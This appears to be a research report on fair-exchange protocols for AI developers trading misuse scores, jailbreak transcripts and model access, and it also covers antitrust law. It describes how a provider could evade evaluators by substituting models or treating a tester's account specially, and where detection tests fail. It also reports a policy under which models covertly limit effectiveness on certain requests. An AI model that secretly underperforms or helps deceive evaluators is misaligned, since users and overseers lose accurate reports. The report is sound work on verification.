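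Neither developer learns even its own score before the swap, because the enclave doesn't show Beta which questions Alpha asked or how Beta's model answered them. This prevents Beta from withdrawing after seeing that it did badly. Beta might still withdraw if it expected a bad score, but it wouldn't know whether Alpha's was worse.

The swap is fair only if nobody breaks the enclave and at least three committee members are honest and available. If three members conspire with Beta, they can open the file before 2 March. Blockchain delays do less harm. If Alpha's hash arrives an hour late, the trade fails and neither developer gets anything new, but both keep their secrets.

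Alpha and Beta can use almost the same procedure for transcripts. Each encrypts its own 1,000 transcripts, divides the key among the committee members, and proves to the other that the shares are genuine. Each then posts a hash of the file it received from the other, and the committee opens the shares of both keys or of neither.

### How large the deposit must be

With a committee in place, Beta gains nothing by quitting. The deposit is meant to deter other kinds of cheating, such as padding the transcripts or forging an attestation.

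Suppose cheating is worth *G* to Beta if it succeeds. Alpha catches it with probability *p*, in which case Beta gains nothing and loses its deposit *D*. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD* to Beta. This is negative if

> *D* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose *G* is $100 million. If Alpha samples 50 transcripts from a batch with 50 worthless ones, *p* is about 0.928 and the deposit has to exceed about $7.8 million. If Beta instead hides a stronger model, and Alpha has only a 0.2 chance of ever finding out, the deposit has to exceed $400 million.

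The formula works for the sampled transcripts because Alpha reads them before it gives up anything of its own. It works less well for the hidden model, which Alpha might discover a year after the trade, long after Beta has read and used Alpha's transcripts. Beta keeps *G* whether or not Alpha catches it, so cheating is worth *G* − *pD*, and the deposit has to exceed *G*/*p*. This is *G* more than under the first formula.

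| Chance of catching Beta | Deposit if Beta then gains nothing | Deposit if Beta keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $400 million | $500 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.928 | $7.8 million | $107.8 million |
| 1 | None | $100 million |

The last row shows why the first formula is misleading for a swap without a committee. If Beta reads Alpha's transcripts and then withholds its own key, everyone sees it, so *p* is 1 and the first formula gives a deposit of zero. But with no deposit to lose, Beta would quit, because it keeps what it has read. The deposit has to be more than $100 million.

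Both formulas assume that Beta is indifferent to risk and that the deposit is the only thing it can lose. A smaller deposit is enough to deter a developer that also fears lawsuits or being shut out of future trades. The formulas also assume that the deposit is still in the contract when Alpha discovers the fraud. If Beta has to leave $500 million there for a year and could otherwise have earned 5% on it, the deposit costs Beta $25 million even if Beta is honest. Alpha has to lock up a similar amount. The developers might reasonably decide that a swap of misuse scores isn't worth that cost.

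The developers would usually do better to spend money on catching fraud. Raising the chance of detection, *p*, from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the larger deposit from $500 million to $200 million. A right to rerun the test after release might raise *p*, as might rewards for employees who report a hidden model.

*G* is the hardest number to estimate. Alpha might estimate that its transcripts are worth $100 million to Beta, while Beta thinks they would help it launch a month earlier and earn an extra $1 billion. Every deposit in the table would then be ten times too small, and Beta would have no reason to correct the mistake.

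Even a deposit large enough to deter Beta might not compensate Alpha, because the formulas depend on Beta's gain and Alpha's loss may be much larger. If Beta pads its transcripts and forfeits $7.8 million, Alpha might still have lost secrets worth $300 million. Alpha also made the trade to learn which attacks work on its model, and it can't get that information from the forfeited deposit. If Alpha releases the model without knowing about an attack and criminals discover it first, the deposit doesn't help their victims.

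Janin and colleagues assume an opponent who wants to make money and won't accept a loss just to hurt the other side. Rivals racing to release the best model fit this description poorly, though strangers selling files online may fit it.

### False accusations

A large deposit could tempt Alpha to accuse Beta falsely. If the contract gives Beta's forfeited $500 million to Alpha, Alpha could make more from one successful false accusation than from the trade. Eckey notes that the contract could instead lock the money forever, which would deter Beta just as well. But Alpha would then get no compensation for a real fraud. A sensible compromise is to pay Alpha's documented costs from the deposit and destroy the rest or give it to a charity that neither developer controls.

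An honest Beta might also lose its deposit, perhaps because a judge mistakes dull transcripts for padding. If this happens with probability *q*, honesty is less attractive, and the larger deposit has to rise from *G*/*p* to *G*/(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.01, it rises from $500 million to about $526 million, and an honest Beta loses an average of about $5 million per trade. If the judge is as likely to punish honest developers as dishonest ones, no deposit, however large, will deter cheating.

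A contract can avoid these mistakes when it checks simple facts, such as whether a key matches its commitment. But settling a dispute may expose the goods. Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini (2022) point out in *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* that FairSwap's proof of misbehaviour puts part of the file on a public blockchain. Suppose Beta is buying Alpha's transcripts. Beta could demand a discount and threaten to file a false complaint if Alpha refuses. If Beta filed it, Beta would lose the dispute and pay the full price, but the complaint would publish whichever part of the file Beta had chosen. Leaking it this way is safer for Beta than posting it online, since complaints are a legitimate part of the protocol.

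A dishonest seller can make a similar threat. In another example from Avizheh and colleagues, the seller sends a wrong file that contains personal information about the buyer, who then can't complain without exposing it. Alpha could do the same to Beta by putting details of Beta's unreleased products into a batch of fake transcripts.

How much a complaint exposes depends on the size of the pieces. If each piece is a whole transcript, a complaint can expose two transcripts. With 32-byte pieces it exposes 64 bytes, or roughly ten words, but the extra hashes make the encrypted file about twice as large as the original. Avizheh and colleagues hide the contents completely by splitting each number in the calculation into random-looking parts, so the parts that appear in a complaint reveal nothing. FileBounty offers a zero-knowledge proof for the same purpose.

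Disputes over keys can do even more damage. In the protocol from *Public Channel-Based Fair Exchange Protocols with Advertising*, the seller sends the encrypted key through the contract. A buyer who says the key is wrong has to publish the secret that decrypts it, so that the contract can repeat the decryption and penalise whichever party lied. But if Beta complains falsely about Alpha's key, anyone can use the published secret to decrypt it. Alpha would then have to hope that nobody else had a copy of the encrypted transcripts. The penalty for a false complaint should therefore be at least as large as the one for quitting.

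The committee design avoids most of these problems for scores, because the enclave creates the key and checks the conditions before anyone can read anything. A human judge would still have to decide a complaint about a hidden model, and the developers should agree in advance that this judge will hear the evidence in private.

### Deliberate stalling

A developer can also do harm without breaking any rule by replying slowly. FileBounty allows 24 hours for each reply. If Beta took 23 hours for each of its 100 batches of transcripts, the swap would last 96 days, and Alpha's deposit would stay locked throughout. The developers should set one deadline for the whole swap, perhaps 48 hours, and a shorter one for each reply.

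In FairSwap, the buyer locks its money before the seller reveals the key, so a seller who never intends to reveal it can tie up the buyer's money until the deadline. Tas and colleagues acknowledge that in Fair Data Exchange, a buyer can instead waste the seller's computing time by repeatedly requesting encrypted files and never paying for a key. This could be a serious nuisance among strangers, but Alpha would stop answering Beta after the second or third unpaid request.

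Stalling is more worrying when a developer uses it to disrupt a rival's release. Suppose Alpha has promised its board that it will compare scores with Beta before launching in March. Beta can join the trade in February, let the enclave run the tests, and then fail to post its hash on 2 March. Beta learns nothing about Alpha's score, but Alpha has to launch without the comparison or wait while the two arrange another trade.

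A penalty for missing a deadline would help, but the contract can't determine why Beta missed it. Beta might be stalling, its computers might have crashed, or the host might never have sent the file. The host could rule out the last excuse by putting the encrypted file in public storage, where both developers can download it. But anyone could then keep a copy, and the scores would become public if three committee members' secret keys leaked five years later. Old scores probably wouldn't matter much, but old transcripts of successful attacks might, so the host should send the transcripts privately.

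Eckey and colleagues designed OptiSwap so that whoever causes a dispute pays the other party's fees. Alpha and Beta could similarly divide each deposit into a small part forfeited for delays and a large part forfeited for fraud. A penalty of perhaps $1 million for a missed deadline would discourage casual stalling without ruining a developer whose servers had failed. That penalty wouldn't deter Beta from delaying a launch worth hundreds of millions to Alpha, so Alpha shouldn't make its release depend on the trade.

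### What outsiders can read

A public blockchain would show when the trade began, how much each side deposited, whether the trade went ahead, and whether anyone complained. The accounts needn't carry the developers' names, but few organisations could lock up $400 million, so a journalist or an investor might easily guess which developers were involved. If the trade failed, people might assume that one of the models had done badly, even if the real reason was a crashed server.

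An observer who knew the formulas might also guess from a very large deposit that the developers were trading something valuable or were unlikely to catch fraud. Alpha and Beta could avoid this by using the same deposit for every trade, though it would have to be large enough for the riskiest one.

For repeated trades, Eckey suggests a state channel. The developers lock their money in a contract once, then run each exchange privately by signing each step and sending it to each other. They return to the blockchain only to close the channel or if one of them stops cooperating. Outsiders would see the channel open and close but would not see the successful trades. A dispute would still be public, so Alpha might tolerate a minor breach to avoid the publicity, and Beta could take advantage of that. If a bank held the deposits under a confidential contract instead, Alpha could dispute a breach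 without publicity.

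## Supplying model access and checking which model answers

A committee can release two file keys together, but it can't release 10 million tokens of model access that way, because the models haven't generated the answers when the trade begins. Alpha and Beta each have to keep a service running for weeks, and either can slow, filter or switch off its own service at any point. A committee could hold the passwords to both APIs, but Alpha and Beta would still control their own servers.

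Access is also harder to check than the transcripts. One hash covers all 1,000 transcripts, but Alpha can send each of Beta's requests to a different model, so even if Beta confirms that the right model answered on Monday, a different one could answer on Tuesday.

### Trading in instalments

Alpha and Beta can divide the access into 100 slices of 100,000 tokens. They take turns supplying one slice each, as in the swap of transcripts in small batches, so whoever stops first is at most one slice ahead.

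In the original payoff example, Beta gained 3 from Alpha's goods and lost 1 by exposing its own. If these amounts are spread evenly over 100 slices, the recipient gains 0.03 from each slice and the supplier loses 0.01. If Beta receives Alpha's 40th slice and withholds its own, it avoids losing 0.01 but gives up a net gain of 0.02 in each of the remaining 60 rounds, or 1.2 in total.

No slices follow the 100th, so once Alpha has supplied its last slice, Beta saves 0.01 by withholding its own and loses nothing. Alpha can predict this, so it withholds its 100th slice too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier slice, back to the first, as in a series of trades with a known end. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) describes this problem in protocols whose last round everyone knows, and prevents it by hiding which round is last. Alpha and Beta could do the same by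 having the contract end the trade with a probability of 1% after each round. By withholding a slice, Beta would then save 0.01 but lose future rounds worth 1.98 on average. However, the trade would have a 26% chance of ending within 30 rounds, before either side had received a third of what it wanted.

A small deposit is simpler. Janin and colleagues prove that honesty is worthwhile in FileBounty by working backwards from the last chunk of the file. The deposits make honesty worthwhile there, so it is also worthwhile at the chunk before, and so on. If exposing the whole model would cost Beta $100 million, supplying the last slice costs it $1 million, and a $2 million deposit is enough. The developers could also make the last slice a single request. Sandholm and Wang point out in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* that reputation can also make an exchange safe. Few companies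 would risk their reputation to avoid answering one request.

The bigger weakness is that some slices are worth far more than others. Suppose Beta mainly wants to know whether Alpha's model can break into a corporate network, and finds out in the third slice. Beta then has little reason to continue, and it avoids 97% of its own exposure by quitting. To prevent this, Beta's deposit would have to start at about $100 million. The contract could return $1 million of it after each slice that Beta supplies.

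Each slice also needs a deadline, to prevent stalling, and a unit of size. Tokens are a poor unit because the supplier counts them. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can misreport how it split an answer into tokens and overcharge significantly without raising suspicion. It recommends charging by the character instead. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which the customer pays for but can't count. The developers could measure slices by the number of requests answered, with a fixed setting for how long the model reasons.

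### Contingent payment for services

A seller of a file can prove that the encrypted file is the right one before the buyer pays for the key. *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, 2017) shows that this method fails for some services. The paper's example is a company that stores a customer's files and charges for proof that it still has them. If the company first proves that it holds such a proof, the customer learns that the company still has the files and has no reason to pay.

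Their solution is to let the customer find this out only when the company collects its money. The company publishes a hash and proves that if it has a valid storage proof, it knows the secret number that produces the hash, and that if it has no valid storage proof, it almost certainly doesn't know the number. The customer can't tell from this whether the company has a valid storage proof. The customer then locks the payment in a contract that pays the company when it reveals the number, and the revealed number shows that the files are safe.

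*Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias, 2022) showed how a customer could still get the storage for free. The customer supplies some of the data the company needs to make its proofs. If those data are faulty, even an honest company can't produce a valid proof or collect its fee. The customer can be fairly confident that the files are safe anyway, because the blockchain shows the company passing other customers' checks month after month.

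Their own protocol requires the customer to prove at the start that its data are well formed. Both sides then lock deposits, with the real amounts hidden. The company sends a proof for each billing period, and the customer checks it. An arbiter settles any complaints before the contract divides the money. Each check takes 90 milliseconds for a 4-gigabyte file.

The protocol works for any service whose delivery the buyer can verify with a proof. For model access, Alpha would have to prove that a model with the agreed weights and settings gave a particular answer to a particular request. The zero-knowledge proofs that can tie a score to a model could also prove this. Pogorelec reported a speed of 110 tokens per second for FlashProve. At that rate, one GPU would take about 25 hours to prove all 10 million tokens, which either developer could easily afford.

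The contract would also need a rule for blocked requests. If a blocked request counts as an answer, Alpha could block everything and still complete the trade. If it doesn't count, Beta could accuse Alpha of not delivering after sending requests that any responsible company would block. The developers could agree on a maximum share of blocked requests, perhaps based on how often the same filters had blocked the 500 misuse questions.

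Both protocols exchange a service for money. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version for software agents that buy services one request at a time. In an ordinary payment channel, a simple kind of state channel, both sides sign each new balance. Whoever acts first can be cheated, because the provider can take the money without answering or the customer can take the answer without signing. In A402, the customer signs a payment that becomes valid only when the provider adds a secret number, which also gives the customer the result. An enclave makes sure that the provider did the work. Each request takes about a third of a second.

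Alpha and Beta could each pay the other for every request, so the payments roughly cancel out. Beta could still stop supplying access and buy Alpha's answers with cash, but only until Alpha noticed and stopped too. All of this depends on the enclave, which A402 assumes nobody can break.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Most research on model substitution concerns companies that sell access to openly available models and might swap in a cheaper one to save money. Alpha might instead swap models to hide its model's abilities or make the model look safer, but Beta can use the same tests.

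*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sends each of 25 prompts about ten times to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If answers from the same source are significantly more alike than answers from different sources, the API is probably not serving the same model. The test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. With 50-token answers, the test would use about 0.1% of Beta's 10 million tokens.

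A provider can defeat this test by mixing in answers from another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed copy, and the test then did no better than chance. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could not distinguish compressed models from the originals, and standard benchmarks hardly could. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model its name was unreliable too, because a one-line instruction often made it give a false one.

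Two methods from 2026 are better at catching partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a general shift and counts the answers that still stand out. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

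*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that checks which model is answering by asking it for random digits or coin tosses. Models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, which gives it a fingerprint. The test doesn't require the weights, but it requires a trusted service for comparison. It can also estimate the share of substituted answers, and the tester can calculate in advance how many requests it will need. However, the paper cites research showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

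### Recomputing answers

A verifier with its own copy of the model can recompute some of the answers, but small rounding differences between computers make exact matches unreliable. In Cai and colleagues' tests, long answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, even with randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead checks one token at a time. The provider and the verifier share the random numbers the model uses to choose tokens. The verifier feeds the provider's answer into its own copy and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each point. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, so the provider has very little freedom to use another model.

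If nobody outside Alpha may hold a copy of its model, Alpha can provide proofs for a sample of the answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its weights once and to some of its calculations for every answer. An auditor then picks a few answers, and the provider proves how far its calculations for them were from those of the committed model. The proof allows for rounding, so the provider doesn't have to switch to a whole-number version of its model. The system slows the service by about 1%.

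| Method | What the tester needs | Amount checked | Detection rate | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sets of answers | Samples from a trusted copy | 250 short answers | Median of 77% for compression or watermarking, 100% for most swaps between models | A compressed copy that gives 20% of the answers |
| Counting surprising answers | The weights | 200 answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with 10% substitution | The previous release, served by its own developer |
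| Asking for random strings | A trusted service | Set by a trial run | 85% on average, with 30% substitution | Substitutes with very similar habits |
| Recomputing tokens | The weights and shared random numbers | 300 tokens | Almost 100% for heavy compression | Some very small changes in settings |
| Proving a random sample | A commitment to the weights | 3,000 answers | 95% with 10% substitution (calculated) | Substitution on far fewer requests |

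The 3,000 answers in the last row come from a pessimistic example in which each check catches only 1% of false answers. If every check were reliable, Beta would need 30 answers for a 96% chance of catching 10% substitution.

Beta should worry most about Alpha substituting its previous release, since Alpha would most likely choose an older and tamer model. Mei and colleagues tried to detect answers from Qwen3.6-27B mixed in with those of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the older model's answers came from its developer's own platform and were up to 400 tokens long, the method caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Alpha would also be serving its models from its own platform.

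### When there is no reference copy

Alpha's model is unreleased, so Beta has no weights or trusted service to compare it with. Beta could instead save the answers from the first slice and compare them with answers to the same prompts in later slices, which is possible because Gao and colleagues also use their test to check whether a service has changed over time. But Beta's comparison would miss a substitution that Alpha had made from the beginning.

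Beta could get a better reference from the score trade. The enclave that runs Beta's 500 questions already holds Alpha's weights and attests to their hash. It could also answer a few hundred prompts asking for random digits and give Beta the answers, which would reveal little about what the model can do. Beta could later send the same prompts through the API and compare the answers. Alpha must not see the prompts in the enclave, or it could recognise them later and send only those to the right model. Beta should also spread them among its ordinary requests, because a burst of requests for random digits would be easy to spot.

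Alternatively, Alpha could prove that a random sample of its answers came from the weights it committed to in the score trade. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider can't tell an auditor's requests from those of ordinary users, but Alpha can, because all of Beta's requests arrive through one account. Recognising Beta doesn't help Alpha, though, if it has to commit to its calculations for every answer before Beta chooses which to check. Alpha would then have to use the committed model for the whole account or risk being caught.

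The strongest option is to serve access from an enclave at a neutral host for the whole trade, so that every answer comes with an attestation. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one GPU, the enclave reduced total output by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The same host could serve both models and stop both services if either developer withdrew, which would also solve the last-slice problem. However, both developers would need to trust the host more, because it would hold their weights for weeks instead of the few hours a score test takes.

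### Special treatment of a tester's account

Alpha can serve exactly the agreed weights and still mislead Beta about how the model behaves. It could add a system prompt to Beta's account, filter Beta's requests more strictly or shorten the model's reasoning. A proof about the weights alone would not reveal these changes.

Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that under a policy in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable and Mythos, the models would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the restriction visible. A rival's safety team could easily send requests that look like frontier LLM development.

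Visible restrictions also affect tests. Anthropic says blocked Fable requests may fall back to Opus 5 if they concern biology or frontier LLM development, and to Opus 4.8 if they concern offensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, API customers must switch this on, and the API labels the affected answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system that sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. If Alpha did this, Beta's misuse questions would be the most likely to reach the wrong model.

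Beta could also lose access altogether. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity can lead to a temporary suspension, and mentions a seven-day period. The suspension covers a customer's whole organisation if the customer doesn't identify its individual users. A week's suspension could make the developers miss several deadlines, and Alpha could use an automatic filter as an excuse to suspend Beta.

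Filters can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released the model with a very broad biology filter and rewrote the filter's rules over the following weeks. If Alpha rewrote its filter rules during the trade, Beta might get different results in slices 10 and 60 from an identical model.

The agreement should therefore fix the system prompt, filters and reasoning settings as well as the weights, and require Alpha to label every blocked or redirected request. A statistical test can detect some unannounced changes but can't identify what changed. In Mei and colleagues' study, one service openly added its own system prompt, and their method flagged that service in 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the type of request.

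For a released model, Beta can check for special treatment by asking someone else to send the same prompts from an ordinary account. It can then use Gao and colleagues' test, which doesn't require the weights, to compare the two sets of answers. An unreleased model has no ordinary customers, but Alpha's staff use it. An evaluator with employee-like access, such as METR has at Anthropic, could send the prompts from a staff account and tell Beta only whether the answers differed.

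### Which kind of access to trade

A released model is the easiest to check and the least useful to trade for, because Beta can already buy access to it. It would still make sense for a first trade, if only to test the metering and filters before either side risks an unreleased model.

Beta will also want some access with reduced safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other in 2025. Vetted security researchers can already ask OpenAI for more permissive models under *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Alpha and Beta could each supply 5 million tokens with the normal filters and 5 million without. Tests with the filters would show how the model will behave for the public, and tests without them would show how much that behavior depends on the filters. Alpha would reasonably want to restrict the unfiltered half to a few named people and computers, because a hacker who broke into Beta's account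 could use it too. OpenAI similarly requires customers to list approved internet addresses before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Deeper access would help Beta test and identify the model. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token, were the best evidence of substitution available from software alone. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect heavy compression when the provider also sent a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. But detailed outputs also reveal more about how a model works and would help a rival distill it. Several large providers restricted one API feature after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full list of token probabilities. Alpha could instead send the detailed outputs to an enclave or a neutral verifier, which would check the answers and tell Beta only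 whether they came from the promised model.

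## Copying, competition law and liability after the exchange

Fair exchange ends at delivery, so the smart contract cannot control what Beta then does with Alpha's score and transcripts or the answers it collected from Alpha's model. Alpha has to rely on limits built into the goods, on its written agreement with Beta and on the law. Because the two developers are rivals, the trade itself can also break competition law, even if both keep every promise.

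### Distilling a model from its answers

To distill Alpha's model, Beta would write prompts in an area where Alpha is ahead, collect the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include written reasoning are more useful, because Beta's model can imitate the steps as well as the result.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's figures don't show how much the three companies' models improved. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

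Alpha offers Beta far less than that. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, it collected about 13 billion tokens, or 1,300 times Alpha's 10 million. Beta couldn't copy a whole model from so little, but it might copy one skill. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, *s1*, on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model, and *s1* beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. At 5,000 tokens per problem, Alpha's 10 million tokens would cover 2,000 problems. Beta's model is presumably much stronger than the one *s1* started from, so it would probably gain less, and mostly in skills where Alpha has a clear lead.

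The transcripts are harder to protect, because Beta is supposed to learn from them. If one of them contains a new jailbreak, Beta will want to train its model to refuse it, so a ban on all training would defeat the purpose of the trade. A more sensible rule would let Beta train on the attackers' prompts but not on the answers Alpha's model gave. That would protect Alpha's work on the model and still let Beta fix the weakness.

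A promise not to retain data, like the one in the 2026 draft agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, is hard to verify, and deleting the files doesn't undo training that has already happened. Alpha could have Beta's testers work on computers that Alpha controls, but Alpha could then watch them and learn what Beta was looking for. A neutral host could keep the logs instead and delete them after an agreed period.

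| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on queries | Copying the model as a whole | Copying one valuable skill |
| Watermark in the answers | Nothing directly, but it may reveal training on them later | Rewording the answers, or using only a few |
| Enclave that returns only a score | Almost all copying | The score itself, which Beta can still leak |
| Contractual ban | Open, documented use by a company that fears lawsuits | Secret use |

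A limit on requests works better here than it does against strangers, because Alpha gives Beta one account and knows who is using it. The companies that Anthropic accused could get around such a limit by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts.

A watermark is a slight statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But if Beta mixed Alpha's 10 million tokens into a billion others, the share would be about 1%. Beta could also have another model reword the answers before training on them. And if Alpha watermarked only the answers it sent to Beta, they would differ from those Alpha's own staff receive, so Beta's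 checks for special treatment might flag the watermark.

The enclave gives the best protection against copying because it outputs only a number from 0 to 500, which contains almost nothing to train on. But it also rules out open-ended exploration, which is why Beta wants access. As a compromise, Beta could send an automated tester into the enclave and receive a short report in an agreed format. If Alpha gives Beta direct access, it should combine a query limit with a contractual ban on copying and accept that some copying may go undetected.

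Trade secret law gives Alpha some protection beyond the ban. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and Alpha can share such information under a confidentiality agreement without losing the protection. However, the act doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a secret. If Beta works out how Alpha's model behaves by querying it, Alpha's case may depend on whether their agreement forbade this. A dispute that puts part of a transcript on a public blockchain is a greater danger, because it could end the protection for that part.

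### When rivals may share information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

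US courts usually apply the rule of reason to a standalone exchange of information, but such an exchange can still be unlawful. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had told each other the latest prices they charged particular customers. The court thought the exchange had stabilised prices, although the companies had not agreed on what to charge.

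European Union law can be stricter. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers informal coordination as well as agreements. If an exchange removes uncertainty about what competitors will do next, the authorities may treat it as a restriction "by object", and then they don't have to prove that it harmed anyone. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's top court held that a single meeting could be enough for unlawful coordination. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that consumers share in its benefits and that its restrictions are necessary.

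In both systems, an unlawful exchange of information remains unlawful if it goes through a go-between. Alpha and Beta should therefore consider what to trade before considering how to trade it. The ranking below is a rough guide.

| Information | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on many models | Low | It helps both companies fix their products and reveals no plans |
| A misuse score for a released model | Low | Anyone can test the model |
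| A misuse score for an unreleased model | Moderate | It may suggest how close the model is to launch |
| Transcripts showing what an unreleased model can do | Moderate to high | They reveal a future product |
| Launch dates, prices, computing budgets | High | They reveal what each company will do next |
| A promise not to launch until a score improves | Highest | It limits output |

Alpha and Beta can lower the risk in the middle rows by having an evaluator remove anything in the transcripts that points to product plans. They could also send the results only to safety staff who have no say over prices or launches. The risk would be harder to remove from Musk's proposal for a rival to review each model shortly before release, because the rival would know from the review itself that a launch is near.

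Unlike the others, the last row doesn't involve an exchange of information. Suppose the smart contract took Beta's deposit if Beta launched a model with more than 20 harmful answers. Even if the developers saw this as a safety rule, a court might see it as an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market. Felstead considers a version in which each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger a pause. This version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

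Courts may not accept safety as a defence for such a restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A plain swap of jailbreaks shouldn't need this defence, because it gives customers two safer products, which is an ordinary benefit to competition.

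### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, so subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

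The alleged agreement began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. He called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

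Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

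The case has some obvious weaknesses. Executives who publicly agree that progress should be slower haven't necessarily agreed to do anything, and according to Levine, the plaintiffs concede that the effect hasn't yet shown up in products. By 3 October the companies had not responded and the court had not certified a class. The responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

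*Buist* concerns the pace of development, which has little to do with a swap of misuse scores. But if two of the defendants began trading data, the plaintiffs could argue that the companies were using the exchange to check on each other's slowdown. A monthly swap of capability scores would be fairly good evidence for that argument, while a trade of jailbreaks would be weak evidence.

### Guidance and exemptions

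American companies have less official guidance on working with competitors than they had a few years ago. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines from 2000. They had already withdrawn healthcare policy statements that protected some kinds of information sharing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the agencies also signalled that they would keep focusing on enforcement against sharing sensitive information.

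The agencies accepted comments until 21 May. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, asked them to restore a safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The safe harbour might help two small developers, but the largest AI companies could easily exceed the 20% limit.

Congress is considering a narrower exemption. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies cooperate against theft, distillation and other attacks by foreign adversaries. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, and price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation,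 a company using the exemption as a defence would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and only for security. The Senate had not held a recorded vote on the bill when the site summarised it. A similar House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) expressly excludes exchanges of price or cost information.

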